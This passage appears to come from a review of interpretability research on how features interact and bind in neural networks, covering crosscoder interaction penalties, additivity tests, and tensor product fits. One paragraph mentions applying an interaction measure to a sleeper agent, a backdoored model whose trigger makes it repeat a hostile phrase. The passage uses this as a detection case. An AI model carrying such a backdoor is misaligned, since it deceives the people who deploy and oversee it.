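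Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) faced the same computational problem in *Interaction Asymmetry*. They define the simplest kind of interaction between groups of latents as one where the mixed derivative is zero, but call penalising high-order derivatives directly "intractable beyond toy data". They instead train their image autoencoder with a penalty on attention weights that discourages each pixel from drawing on more than one group.

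Even if a Hessian penalty were practical to compute, training with it could hide a conjunction by merging the star and coffee latents into a single input latent, as with the Jacobian penalty. Training would also have to discourage such compound latents, for instance by limiting the size of the dictionary.

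## Measuring and penalising interactions between features

Researchers can also measure interactions between features without computing second derivatives. One method uses a layer's weights to calculate how much the features at each neuron could affect one another, and it takes little enough compute to use as a training penalty. Another method removes random sets of latents and measures how well the latents' separate effects predict their combined effect.

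### One dictionary for several layers

The weight-based method uses crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced. An SAE describes a single layer, so a feature that persists through ten layers may appear as ten separate latents. A crosscoder computes one set of latents from the activations h₁, h₂, … of several layers, then rebuilds each layer from that set:

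z = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + … + b)

ĥₗ = Dₗz + cₗ

Each crosscoder latent has a decoder direction for every layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that these directions often drift from layer to layer even where the feature stays strong. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder needed far fewer latents than separate SAEs to reach the same loss, but took about twice as much compute to train.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* examines how much of a model's performance the features explain without any account of how they combine. It approaches this through proofs of the model's loss. Running the model on every example proves its loss, but understanding the model should make a shorter proof possible. If each feature passed through a layer independently, the proof could handle features one at a time. When several features feed into the same neuron, handling them separately introduces an error, and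 the paper uses the size of that error to measure interaction.

### The error at one neuron

Take a ReLU neuron with input weights w and bias β. A latent with value zⱼ and decoder direction dⱼ contributes pⱼ = zⱼ(w·dⱼ) to the neuron's input, so the neuron outputs

ReLU(p₁ + p₂ + … + β).

The shortcut keeps only the dominant feature i, whose contribution pᵢ is largest in absolute value, and replaces the output with ReLU(pᵢ + β). The slope of ReLU is never more than 1, so its output cannot change by more than its input does, and the error is at most the sum of |pⱼ| over the other features. For example, with contributions of 3, 1 and −0.5 and a bias β of −1, the neuron outputs 2.5 and the shortcut gives 2, so the error is 0.5, within the limit of 1.5.

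The interaction between feature j and the dominant feature is |pⱼ|, j's part of this limit, times the length of the neuron's output weights, divided by the typical size of the layer's activations. The project's first proposal, in 2025, instead used the ratio of the smaller contribution to the larger one.

This measure does not depend on the bias, so it cannot show whether two features act jointly or merely add up. The table uses two features that contribute 3 and 1, and omits the scaling factors.

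| Bias | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Mixed difference | Interaction measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The measure is 1 both when the neuron has a bias of 0 and adds the features, and when it has a bias of −3 and detects their conjunction. The measure is still useful as an upper limit, because the mixed difference at the neuron cannot exceed it. If the measure is near zero, the two features have almost no joint effect at that neuron.

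### Turning the measure into a penalty

The training penalty is the average of |pⱼ| over all features except the dominant one, across neurons, layers and tokens, multiplied by a strength λ. Training can't lower this penalty just by shrinking every contribution, because the contributions must still add up to roughly the neuron's real input. If that input is 4, contributions of 2, 1 and 1 are penalised for the two smaller ones, while a single contribution of 4 has no penalty. The penalty therefore pushes each neuron to take its input from one feature. The computation required grows with the number of features, not the number of pairs.

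The main experiments used a four-layer, 33-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 latents, about 20 of them active per token. Without the penalty, the dominant feature supplied an average of 30 per cent of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. The penalty raised this to 60 per cent with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 92 per cent with a 25 per cent increase in reconstruction error.

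For each token, the researchers then deleted all but the dominant feature at each neuron and measured how much of the MLP's benefit to the model remained. In the second layer, a crosscoder with λ = 200 kept 63 per cent of the benefit of its full reconstruction, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. Different neurons can rely on different features, so this does not mean that one feature per token is enough.

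Stronger penalties made reconstructions worse. At λ = 1,000, the full reconstruction in that layer recovered only half as much of the model's performance as an unpenalised one. Reconstructions were also much worse in deeper layers, even with every feature kept, so the second-layer result may not carry over to the last layer.

The measure counts ordinary addition as interaction, so the 63 per cent figure alone does not show that joint effects became weaker. Better evidence comes from a comparison with the Shapley–Taylor index, which averages mixed differences over many combinations of the other active features. The penalty shifted the neurons' output from pairs of features to single features by this index too.

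The penalty failed on a small network trained on modular addition, as it should, because each neuron in that network needs both a sine and a cosine component. Reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share passed 60 per cent.

The penalty may have reduced interactions partly by creating compound features, a risk it shares with Jacobian penalties. The penalised crosscoder contains many near-duplicate latents. Its twentieth most similar pair has a cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.76 in the ordinary crosscoder. In its most similar pair, one latent responds to the comma after "Once upon a time" and the other to the comma after "One day". A crosscoder that could combine a comma feature with a story-opening feature would not need both latents. The penalised latents were about as easy for a language model to explain as the ordinary ones, but that test does not count duplicates.

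The pairs with the highest scores don't look much like conjunctions. In the ordinary crosscoder, the top 20 pairs all include the same latent, which represents conflict and plot twists and probably just makes large contributions to many neurons. In the penalised crosscoder, the top pair is "liked" and "loved", two latents that point in nearly the same direction.

Grouping latents by their interactions produced mostly interpretable clusters. Given descriptions of some members of a cluster, GPT-4o picked another member from five candidates 66 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Clusters based on similarity alone might do as well.

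The researchers also tried the measure on a sleeper agent, a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat a hostile phrase. The trigger and part of the phrase had unusually strong interactions, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no such text. They present this as an initial finding.

### How much of a model's output is additive

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* measures the joint effects of latents on the model's answer, instead of on single neurons, by removing random combinations of a prompt's 16 most active latents. Working at one layer and one token, the researchers kept each of the 16 with probability one half and subtracted the contributions zᵢdᵢ of the rest. They left everything else in the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded a number, usually the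 score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one.

They repeated this for 384 random subsets per prompt. They fitted an additive model and a pairwise model on 256 of the subsets and tested both on the other 128. The additive model has a constant and one effect per latent, and the pairwise model adds a term for each pair of latents. The share of variance left unexplained at order 1 is the additive model's squared error divided by the variance of the output, and the share at order 2 is the same ratio for the pairwise model.

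Two latents have only four subsets. The best additive model misses each output by a quarter of the mixed difference, so its squared error is 1/16 of the squared mixed difference. The pairwise model fits all four outputs exactly.

| Output | Neither | a only | b only | Both | Mixed difference | Variance | Left at order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
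| a + b + ab | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.19 | 5% |
| ab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 33% |
| Exactly one of a and b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.25 | 100% |

Even a pure conjunction is two-thirds additive by this definition. The best additive model of ab is −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b, which is wrong on every subset but roughly tracks ab. With more latents, a joint effect becomes harder to see. Suppose each of 16 latents adds 1 to the output and one pair adds a further 1 when both are present. The joint effect is as large as any latent's own effect but accounts for only 1.3 per cent of the variance.

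The table gives the median share left at order 1, over 1,000 prompts per task.

| Task | Gemma-3 4B, layer 22 | Mistral-7B, layer 24 | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Choosing a pronoun | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Recalling a fact | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Naming the indirect object | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
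| Comparing two numbers | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

An additive model therefore explained about 92 to 98 per cent of the variation at these layers. The true figures are probably slightly higher, because the reported error includes error from fitting to a limited sample. Pairs of features often accounted for most of the remaining variation. Their share of it was 76 to 83 per cent for copying, facts and indirect objects in Mistral, but only 28 per cent for comparing numbers in Gemma.

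Joint effects were usually much larger when the researchers intervened at earlier layers. At the earliest layers they tested in these three models, the additive model left between 11 and 32 per cent of the variance unexplained. For facts in Mistral, the unexplained share fell from 27 per cent at layer 8 to 5.5 per cent at layer 24. A later intervention leaves fewer layers in which latents can combine. There were exceptions, such as copying in Llama, where the share rose from 20 per cent at layer 8 to 26 per cent at layer 27.

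The choice of directions also matters. The researchers rewrote the same 16 contributions as random mixtures of one another, with the same total, and repeated the test. The SAE's own latents left less variance than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the latents left 2.2 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the mixtures. Even without a penalty on interactions, ordinary SAE training thus finds directions whose effects are closer to additive than those of random directions in the same space.

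The much larger joint effects in the steering experiment on Llama are hard to compare with these figures. That experiment applied steering directions at 16 different layers and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, and that threshold can create joint effects by itself. The share left at order 1 also varied widely by subject, from 22 per cent in engineering to 92 per cent in chemistry. In law, the pairwise model predicted new combinations worse than the additive model did, which suggests overfitting.

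### A small share can decide the answer

The most likely reading of the crosscoder and behaviour results is that features share neurons widely but have much weaker joint effects on the output. An ordinary crosscoder loses most of an MLP's benefit when each neuron keeps only one feature, yet separate effects predict most of a model's behaviour. These results can both be true because a neuron that sums ten features and stays above its threshold depends on all ten, while their effects are still additive. However, the evidence for wide sharing and the evidence for weak joint effects come from very different models, one of which writes only simple stories.

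Work on input tokens also suggests that few interactions matter. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that a text usually has 50 to 150 important interactions among its tokens, although even 20 tokens have more than a million subsets.

Interactions can determine who goes with what even when they are few or weak. Suppose that latents a and b each raise the scores of both "Paris" and "London" by 5, and that their product raises "Paris" by a further 1. With both latents present, "Paris" wins by 11 to 10, solely because of the product. Yet terms in a or b alone (order 1) leave only 0.4 per cent of the variance in the "Paris" score unexplained. In the difference between the two scores, everything except the product cancels, and order 1 terms leave 33 per cent of the variance unexplained. Most of the six tasks used such differences, but the factual one used the score of the correct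 answer alone.

The result also depends on whether a test removes information or swaps it. In the approximation that Feng and colleagues used for binding, the chance of a correct answer changes only with the product of a name's tag and an attribute's tag. If a test removed tags at random, an order-1 model, which only adds the separate effects of the two tags, would leave a third of the variance unexplained. If the test instead switched each tag between two opposite values, the same model would explain none of the variance, because neither tag has any effect by itself.

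The behaviour study removed latents only at a single token, so it could not detect a product between a latent at "Alice" and another at "Paris". *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a small network that could not answer questions without that kind of product, although nearly everything it stores is additive. The network's first layer stores each fact under an address that is roughly the sum of an entity part and a relation part. Its second layer finds the right fact by matching queries with keys, which is a multiplication.

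Even with a suitable test, averaging over many texts can hide such cases. If the share left at order 1 is 4 per cent on 99 prompts and 50 per cent on the hundredth, the mean is about 4.5 per cent and the median is 4 per cent. Most sentences in ordinary text do not contain two people and two cities that a reader could pair wrongly, so a penalty averaged over such text also provides little incentive during training to preserve the interactions that distinguish the correct pairing.

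## Tests of whether role–filler structure can be recovered

In a more direct test of binding, a researcher guesses which filler occupies which role, builds a vector from that guess alone, and substitutes it for the network's own activation. If the network still produces the correct output, the guess contains enough information for the network to do the task.

### Fitting a tensor product to a network

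McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, introduced a tool for this, the tensor product decomposition network. They studied networks with two parts: an encoder that compresses a sequence of digits into one vector, and a decoder that writes its answer from that vector. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns each digit a role. With left-to-right roles, the sequence 5, 2, 4 has 5 in the role "first", 2 in "second" and 4 in "third".
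2. Give each digit a filler vector f and each role a vector r, with values to be learned.
3. Adjust these vectors and a matrix W until W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) is as close as possible to the encoder's vector for the same sequence.
4. Feed the fitted vectors to the original decoder, with no further training, and count how often it writes the right answer. This share is the substitution accuracy.

The fourth step makes the test sensitive to binding. A fit with a small error could still lose the order of the digits, but then the decoder could not distinguish 5, 2, 4 from 4, 2, 5.

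McCoy and colleagues compared six role schemes. In five of them, a digit's role is its position from the left, its position from the right, both positions together, its two neighbours, or its place in a tree. The sixth scheme gives every digit the same role, so it records which digits are present but not their order. The table shows substitution accuracy for networks that read and write in one direction, averaged over five training runs.

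| Task | From left | From right | Both ends | Neighbours | Tree | No order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sequence | 87% | 11% | 99% | 28% | 25% | 0% |
| Reverse it | 6% | 99% | 100% | 18% | 20% | 0% |
| Alternate digits from the two ends | 27% | 18% | 99% | 63% | 36% | 0% |
| Sort the digits | 90% | 90% | 92% | 88% | 89% | 89% |

Roles that encode each item's position from both ends fit the first three tasks almost perfectly. The one-sided schemes suggest that the copying network mostly encodes position from the left and the reversing network from the right. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and the order-free scheme fits the sorting network about as well as the others do, so that network seems to have discarded the order.

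None of the role schemes fitted a copying network with a bidirectional encoder and decoder. That network was right only 83 per cent of the time, so it may never have learned a reliable code for order. Alternatively, it may use a code that McCoy and colleagues did not try.

### Sentence encoders that look like bags of words

The results were much weaker for four networks that turn English sentences into vectors. Errors were scaled so that fitting random vectors gives an error of 1. For InferSent, which learned from pairs of sentences that agree or contradict each other, the best role scheme had an error of 0.16 and the order-free scheme 0.19. McCoy and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original vectors and checked whether the classifiers gave the same answers for the fitted ones. Structured roles had no clear advantage on sentiment, paraphrase and similarity tasks.

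Tree roles did help on a fourth task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. For SPINN, an encoder that builds its vector along a parse tree, classifiers agreed on 76 per cent of examples with tree roles and 58 per cent with order-free roles.

Analogies between sentences also gave evidence of structure. If roles count from the left, "I see now" minus "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know", because "now" is the third word both times. If roles count from the right, adding "now" changes every other word's role, so the equation should fail. For all four encoders, the least accurate analogies were those that should hold only when order is ignored, so the encoders kept some information about order. Even so, an order-free description accounted for most of each vector.

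### Learning the roles

A researcher who guesses the wrong role scheme will miss the structure. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019), Soulos, McCoy and colleagues therefore used a second network to assign the roles. Their method, ROLE, reads the sequence and gives each word a weighted mixture of 50 learned role vectors. A penalty pushes each mixture towards a single role.

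The test used SCAN, an artificial task that translates commands into actions. For instance, "jump opposite left" becomes "turn left, turn left, jump". The network analysed translated 98.5 per cent of new commands correctly.

| Roles | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned mixtures | 94.8% |
| Learned, then refitted with one role per word | 92.4% |
| Neighbouring words | 44.0% |
| Position from both ends | 10.7% |
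| Position from the left | 6.7% |
| No order | 4.5% |

Soulos and colleagues could also interpret the learned roles. Role 30 applied only to the word "and", and role 17 appeared only in commands that contained "after". Most of the others marked positions within a subcommand. The researchers turned these patterns into a set of rules, which predicted every role correctly in 98.7 per cent of test commands.

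They then edited the network's vectors. Subtracting the fitted vector for "opposite" in its role and adding the one for "around" changed the output to the actions for the new command. Long series of such edits also changed the output correctly with high accuracy, so the decoder uses the parts that ROLE found.

Learned roles are less like Smolensky's slots than hand-made roles are. In one example, the role learner assigns role 17 to the word "opposite" because "after" occurs elsewhere in the command, so the role carries information about another word. A role learner with enough roles could fit almost any encoding by giving each context its own role, so the small number of roles and the simple rules behind them matter as much as the 94.8 per cent figure.

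ROLE again recovered little role–filler structure from the sentence encoders. For InferSent, its error was only 7 per cent lower than the order-free scheme's. Soulos and colleagues did not try transformers, because ROLE needs a single vector for the whole sentence and a transformer represents a sentence with one vector per token.

### Seven language models

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by starting with the activation at the full stop. In a model that processes text from left to right, this is the first activation that can contain the whole sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reproduce the preceding sentence or list from that activation in seven open models, including Llama-3.1-8b, Gemma-3-27b and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b.

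For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoders were always right, even when given tensor product approximations that used the roles subject, verb and object. Any noun could be the subject or the object, so a code that ignored order would have failed. With more varied sentences, roles based on position fitted better than roles based on grammar, which suggests that the representation at the full stop mostly encodes word order.

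On those varied sentences, the decoders did better with the fitted vectors than with the real activations. In GPT-OSS's middle layer, accuracy rose from 71 to 96 per cent. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the model has a noisy tensor product structure and that the fit removes the noise. That may be right, but the fit also receives the correct words and roles as input, so it can restore information that the model had lost.

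A separately trained decoder cannot show what the model itself uses, so the next experiment replaced GPT-OSS's own activations with role–filler approximations, at every layer, for every input token that varied between problems. The six tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting what a short program returns, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. In the best scheme, each token's activations represented that token and every token before it, with roles such as "subject noun, as recorded at the object's adjective". With this scheme, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's on every task.

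The fitted vectors for the arithmetic problem 7 + −6 × 3 have a term for each number in its position but no joint term for −6 and 3. GPT-OSS could still solve such problems, so it presumably multiplies at later tokens, after the part of the input that the researchers replaced.

The strongest evidence for binding comes from edits that change a word's role but not the word itself. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted "polite" as an object adjective and added it as a subject adjective. GPT-OSS should then respond as if the economists were polite. Edits of this kind worked 98 per cent of the time. Moving a prepositional phrase worked 89 per cent of the time, and the average over 31 types of edit was 90 per cent. When they edited only the moved word's own activations, role changes worked much less often, though replacing one word with another still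 mostly worked. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over several tokens.

In all these tests the researchers supplied the roles. The code task used 3,771 of them, and the work on GPT-OSS took over 3,000 hours of GPU time. The method can confirm a structure that someone has already worked out in sentences from a fixed set of templates, but it doesn't yet find roles in ordinary text. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses probes to read tensor product structure out of activations instead of rebuilding the activations.

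### Pairs the fit has never seen

A tensor product fit can succeed on a network that has no general scheme for binding. For example, a network might store an unrelated vector for each filler–role pair, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". If the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, their outer product can uniquely identify each pair, and W can map it to the stored vector.

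McCoy and colleagues tested whether a network stores unrelated vectors for different filler–role pairs by leaving some pairs out of the fitting. For example, the fitting data might exclude C in third position, even though the network had been given sequences with C there. If the vectors are unrelated, the missing one can't be inferred from the vectors for C in other positions. At best, the fit could place the letters whose pairs were included and guess the rest, which would succeed 1/n! of the time with n missing pairs, or one time in six with three.

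They tested this reasoning on two encoders they built by hand, one using tensor products and the other using a random vector for each role–filler pair. The fit reproduced both encoders almost perfectly on familiar pairs. On unfamiliar pairs, it did well on the tensor product encoder but failed completely on the other, so high substitution accuracy alone is weak evidence that binding is systematic.

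Most of the trained networks passed. The fits did better than guessing for all seven language models, except in some of the earliest layers, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. But the result depended on a penalty that keeps the filler and role vectors small. On full-stop activations with five unfamiliar pairs, accuracy in three models was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent with it, so ordinary fitting had missed systematic structure that was present.

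### Why a close fit does not identify the mechanism

Even a fit that passes this test leaves open how the network binds. The reason is the matrix W. Split W into one block for each entry of the role vector, and the fitted vector for a single pair becomes

W(f⊗r) = r₁W₁f + r₂W₂f + … = A_r f, where A_r = r₁W₁ + r₂W₂ + …

When a tensor product of role and filler vectors is followed by an unconstrained linear map, each role amounts to a matrix A_r that acts on its filler. With two roles and fillers x and y, the result is A₁x + A₂y, which is the additive matrix binding that Wattenberg and Viégas describe. The two models can express the same functions, so they fit any data equally well. The tensor product is more restrictive only if the role vectors have fewer dimensions than there are roles, because the role matrices must then all be linear combinations of a smaller set of shared matrices.

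Two other codes also fit exactly. In the table, a and b are two fillers, and the last column is the mixed difference, (a in role 1 − b in role 1) − (a in role 2 − b in role 2).

| How the network stores filler f in role r | Tensor product that matches it | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|
| A matrix for each role: A_r f | Role vectors with a single 1 | (A₁ − A₂)(a − b) |
| A strength for each role: s_r f | Role vectors with one entry, s_r | (s₁ − s₂)(a − b) |
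| An added tag: f + t_r | A 1 appended to both vectors | 0 |

In the third row, the appended ones make f and t_r themselves appear among the products, so W can select them and give everything else zero weight. A network that adds a tag to each token, like those Feng and Steinhardt found, would therefore get a perfect tensor product fit even though its activations contain no product of filler and role.

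McCoy and colleagues accept part of this, noting that a good fit doesn't show which vector symbolic architecture a network uses, because all the major ones are special cases of their model. They also say they aren't claiming that networks compute tensor products. Their results support the weaker conclusion that GPT-OSS relies on a systematic way of combining fillers and roles. The mixed difference could narrow down how fillers and roles combine, because it is zero for added tags and generally nonzero for the other two codes.

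### A circuit that adds

Researchers can check the mechanism directly in small networks. The network with additive addresses in *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* has two attention layers and no MLPs, and *Investigating Relational Composition* describes it in more detail. Each prompt listed five to eight facts in the form "entity, relation, value", with a comma after each fact, then named a relation and an entity and asked for the value. The network learned to answer every question correctly.

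Each attention layer has two heads. At the comma after a fact, one head in the first layer writes an address for the entity and relation, and the other writes the value, or payload. To see how the network builds the address, the researchers averaged it for each of 1,000 entity–relation pairs and fitted

address ≈ average + entity vector + relation vector.

This explained 99.8 per cent of the variation between pairs. What remains for any product of entity and relation is 0.2 per cent.

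Addition is enough here because each fact has its own comma token, which keeps that fact's entity and relation separate from those of other facts. The second layer's queries then pick out the right comma. If a matching entity adds 1 to the attention score and a matching relation adds another 1, the correct fact scores 2 and a fact that shares only one of them scores 1. In the real network, the right comma scored about 100 points higher on average than the highest-scoring wrong one, and it ranked first on every test prompt.

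The network's answer depended on which fact carried the address that matched the question. When the researchers copied that address to the wrong fact, the network no longer clearly favoured either value. When they also corrupted the original address, it favoured the wrong fact's value by about as much as it had previously favoured the right one.

A tensor product model with the roles "entity" and "relation" would fit these addresses almost perfectly, as the third row of the table above implies. It would correctly describe the contents of one comma, but a researcher who took the outer products literally would look for multiplication in the first layer's output instead of the second layer's attention scores.

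### What the SAEs found

The researchers trained two SAEs on the comma activations, each with 1,024 latents of which eight could be active. Both reconstructed more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the network still answered every question when it ran on SAE reconstructions. For each entity, relation or value, they then found the single latent that detected it best and measured its F1 score.

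| Activation | What the latent should detect | Average best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the address head | Entity | 0.59 |
| Output of the address head | Relation | 0.78 |
| Both heads combined | Value | 0.96 |
| Both heads combined | Entity and relation together | 0.20 |

A linear probe identified the entity–relation pair perfectly from either activation. The researchers conclude that the SAE does not expose the address as clean features, although the activations contain the information and the network uses it.

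The lowest score is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because a correct factored dictionary would also score low on pairs. If the address is the sum of an entity vector and a relation vector, the best dictionary would have separate latents for entities and relations, and none for pairs. Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 100 entities and 10 relations. A perfect latent for one entity fires on all ten of its relations, so as a detector of one particular pair it has perfect recall but only 10% precision. Its F1 is 0.18, close to the 0.195 that the SAE achieved.

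The scores of 0.59 and 0.78 are harder to explain away, because the entity and relation vectors are exactly what an SAE should find. The code was almost exactly additive, and the dictionary had more than enough capacity. The SAE, which is also additive, still recovered the vectors only partly, so adding product terms to the decoder, as PolySAE does, would not address the cause.

### Order stored as strength

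*Order by Scale* (2025) describes a different code, again in a small attention-only transformer. The network has to compress two tokens into one vector and then copy them in order. It stores a weighted sum of the two token vectors, and the relative weights show which token came first. The more obvious solutions would use a different direction for each position.

If the first and second words had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, "cat, dog" would be 0.7 × cat + 0.3 × dog, and "dog, cat" would be 0.3 × cat + 0.7 × dog. An SAE with one latent for each animal would preserve the order in the latents' values. An analysis that recorded only which latents were active would lose the order, as would one that used only their product, which is 0.21 in both cases. Subtracting the dog latent from the cat latent would preserve it, giving 0.4 for "cat, dog" and −0.4 for "dog, cat".

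If each role had a constant weight, a tensor product would also fit perfectly, with that weight as the role vector's only entry. But Smolensky's exact unbinding requires linearly independent role vectors, and two one-entry vectors are never linearly independent. The decoder has to compare the weights, which no linear unbinding step does. If the weights vary between sequences and only their ranking is reliable, fixed role vectors will also fit less well.

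*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) trained SAEs on the same kind of network. In one SAE, a single latent's value correlated at 0.81 with how much more the network attended to the first token than to the second. For 98 per cent of latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Scaling this single latent made the network swap its two outputs in 49.8 per cent of all cases and in 77.8 per cent of the cases where the latent was active, which implies that it was active on about 64 per cent of inputs.

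Here an ordinary SAE recovers relational information in a form that controls the output. The network is very small and the task is artificial, and *Order by Scale* leaves the search for such codes in language models to future work. Still, the result shows that a latent's exact value can carry structure, which counts against the common practice of describing latents by the texts that activate them.

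### Recall in GPT-J is not linear

The small networks had to bind items that appeared in the prompt, but a language model also has to combine an entity with a relation when it recalls a fact, such as the colour of a banana. Hernandez and colleagues found that for many relations, a single linear map takes a model's activation for an entity to its attribute, though with mixed accuracy. *Relational composition during attribute retrieval in GPT is not purely linear* (2024) examined where such linear maps fail in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

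The map had limits because it carried over better between facts that GPT-J recalled accurately and between entities with similar meanings. The second factor suggests that how GPT-J combines a relation with an entity depends on the entity. The study compares this with human judgements of adjectives, whose effect also varies with the noun they modify.

The dependence on similarity counts against a simple product as well as a simple sum. If the attribute were a bilinear function of the relation and the entity, fixing the relation would leave a linear map of the entity, and the same map would work for entities as different as bananas and fire engines. A nonlinear function of the entity that is roughly linear among similar entities would produce this dependence. Recall may also work differently from binding within a prompt, so the result doesn't contradict the additive address.

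### What a fair comparison would need

These studies use different networks, tasks and scores, so they cannot show whether additive or multiplicative tools are better at recovering bindings. A fair test would apply both to the same activations, with the way those activations store the binding known in advance. Researchers could write several encoders by hand and train only the decoders, as McCoy and colleagues did for their two controls. One encoder could add tags, another use a matrix for each role, a third vary the strength, and a fourth store an unrelated vector for every pair. If a tool recovers the same structure from all four, it is not identifying the mechanism.

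As in any test of binding, the texts would have to swap fillers between roles, and some role–filler pairs would have to be absent from the tool's training data. Scoring should give credit for a factored answer, which the F1 for entity–relation pairs does not, and should use the latents' values, not just whether they are active. The researchers should also swap the roles that each tool finds and check that the network's answer changes to match.

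Both tools would also need the same information, and existing comparisons are weakest on this point. A tensor product fit receives the words and their roles, while an SAE receives only activations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* shows how much this matters by comparing three SAEs on simple subject–verb–object sentences: an ordinary one, one also trained on labels such as "actor as subject", and one computed from a tensor product fit. The score is the chance that a latent is higher on a sentence that has its word in its role than on one that doesn't, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

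| Model | Ordinary SAE | SAE with labels | SAE from tensor product fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| OLMo2-13B | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The SAE from the tensor product fit beats the ordinary one on every model, by 27 points on ModernBERT. But the SAE with labels, which involves no products, does about as well on most of the models, so most of the gap seems to come from knowing the roles. The ordinary SAE reconstructs the activations slightly better, explaining 98 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 96 per cent.

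This is the closest any of these studies comes to a direct comparison of SAEs and tensor products, but it was meant to show that the two are compatible, not to decide between them. It also scores only pairs that were in both methods' training data, and the two should differ most on pairs that were not. An SAE with a latent for each pair would have no latent for "scientist as subject" if that pair was missing from its training data, while a tensor product fit could build the pair from "scientist" and "subject". An exploratory experiment in the same paper found that tensor product fits do extend to missing pairs, but it did not test SAEs on them.
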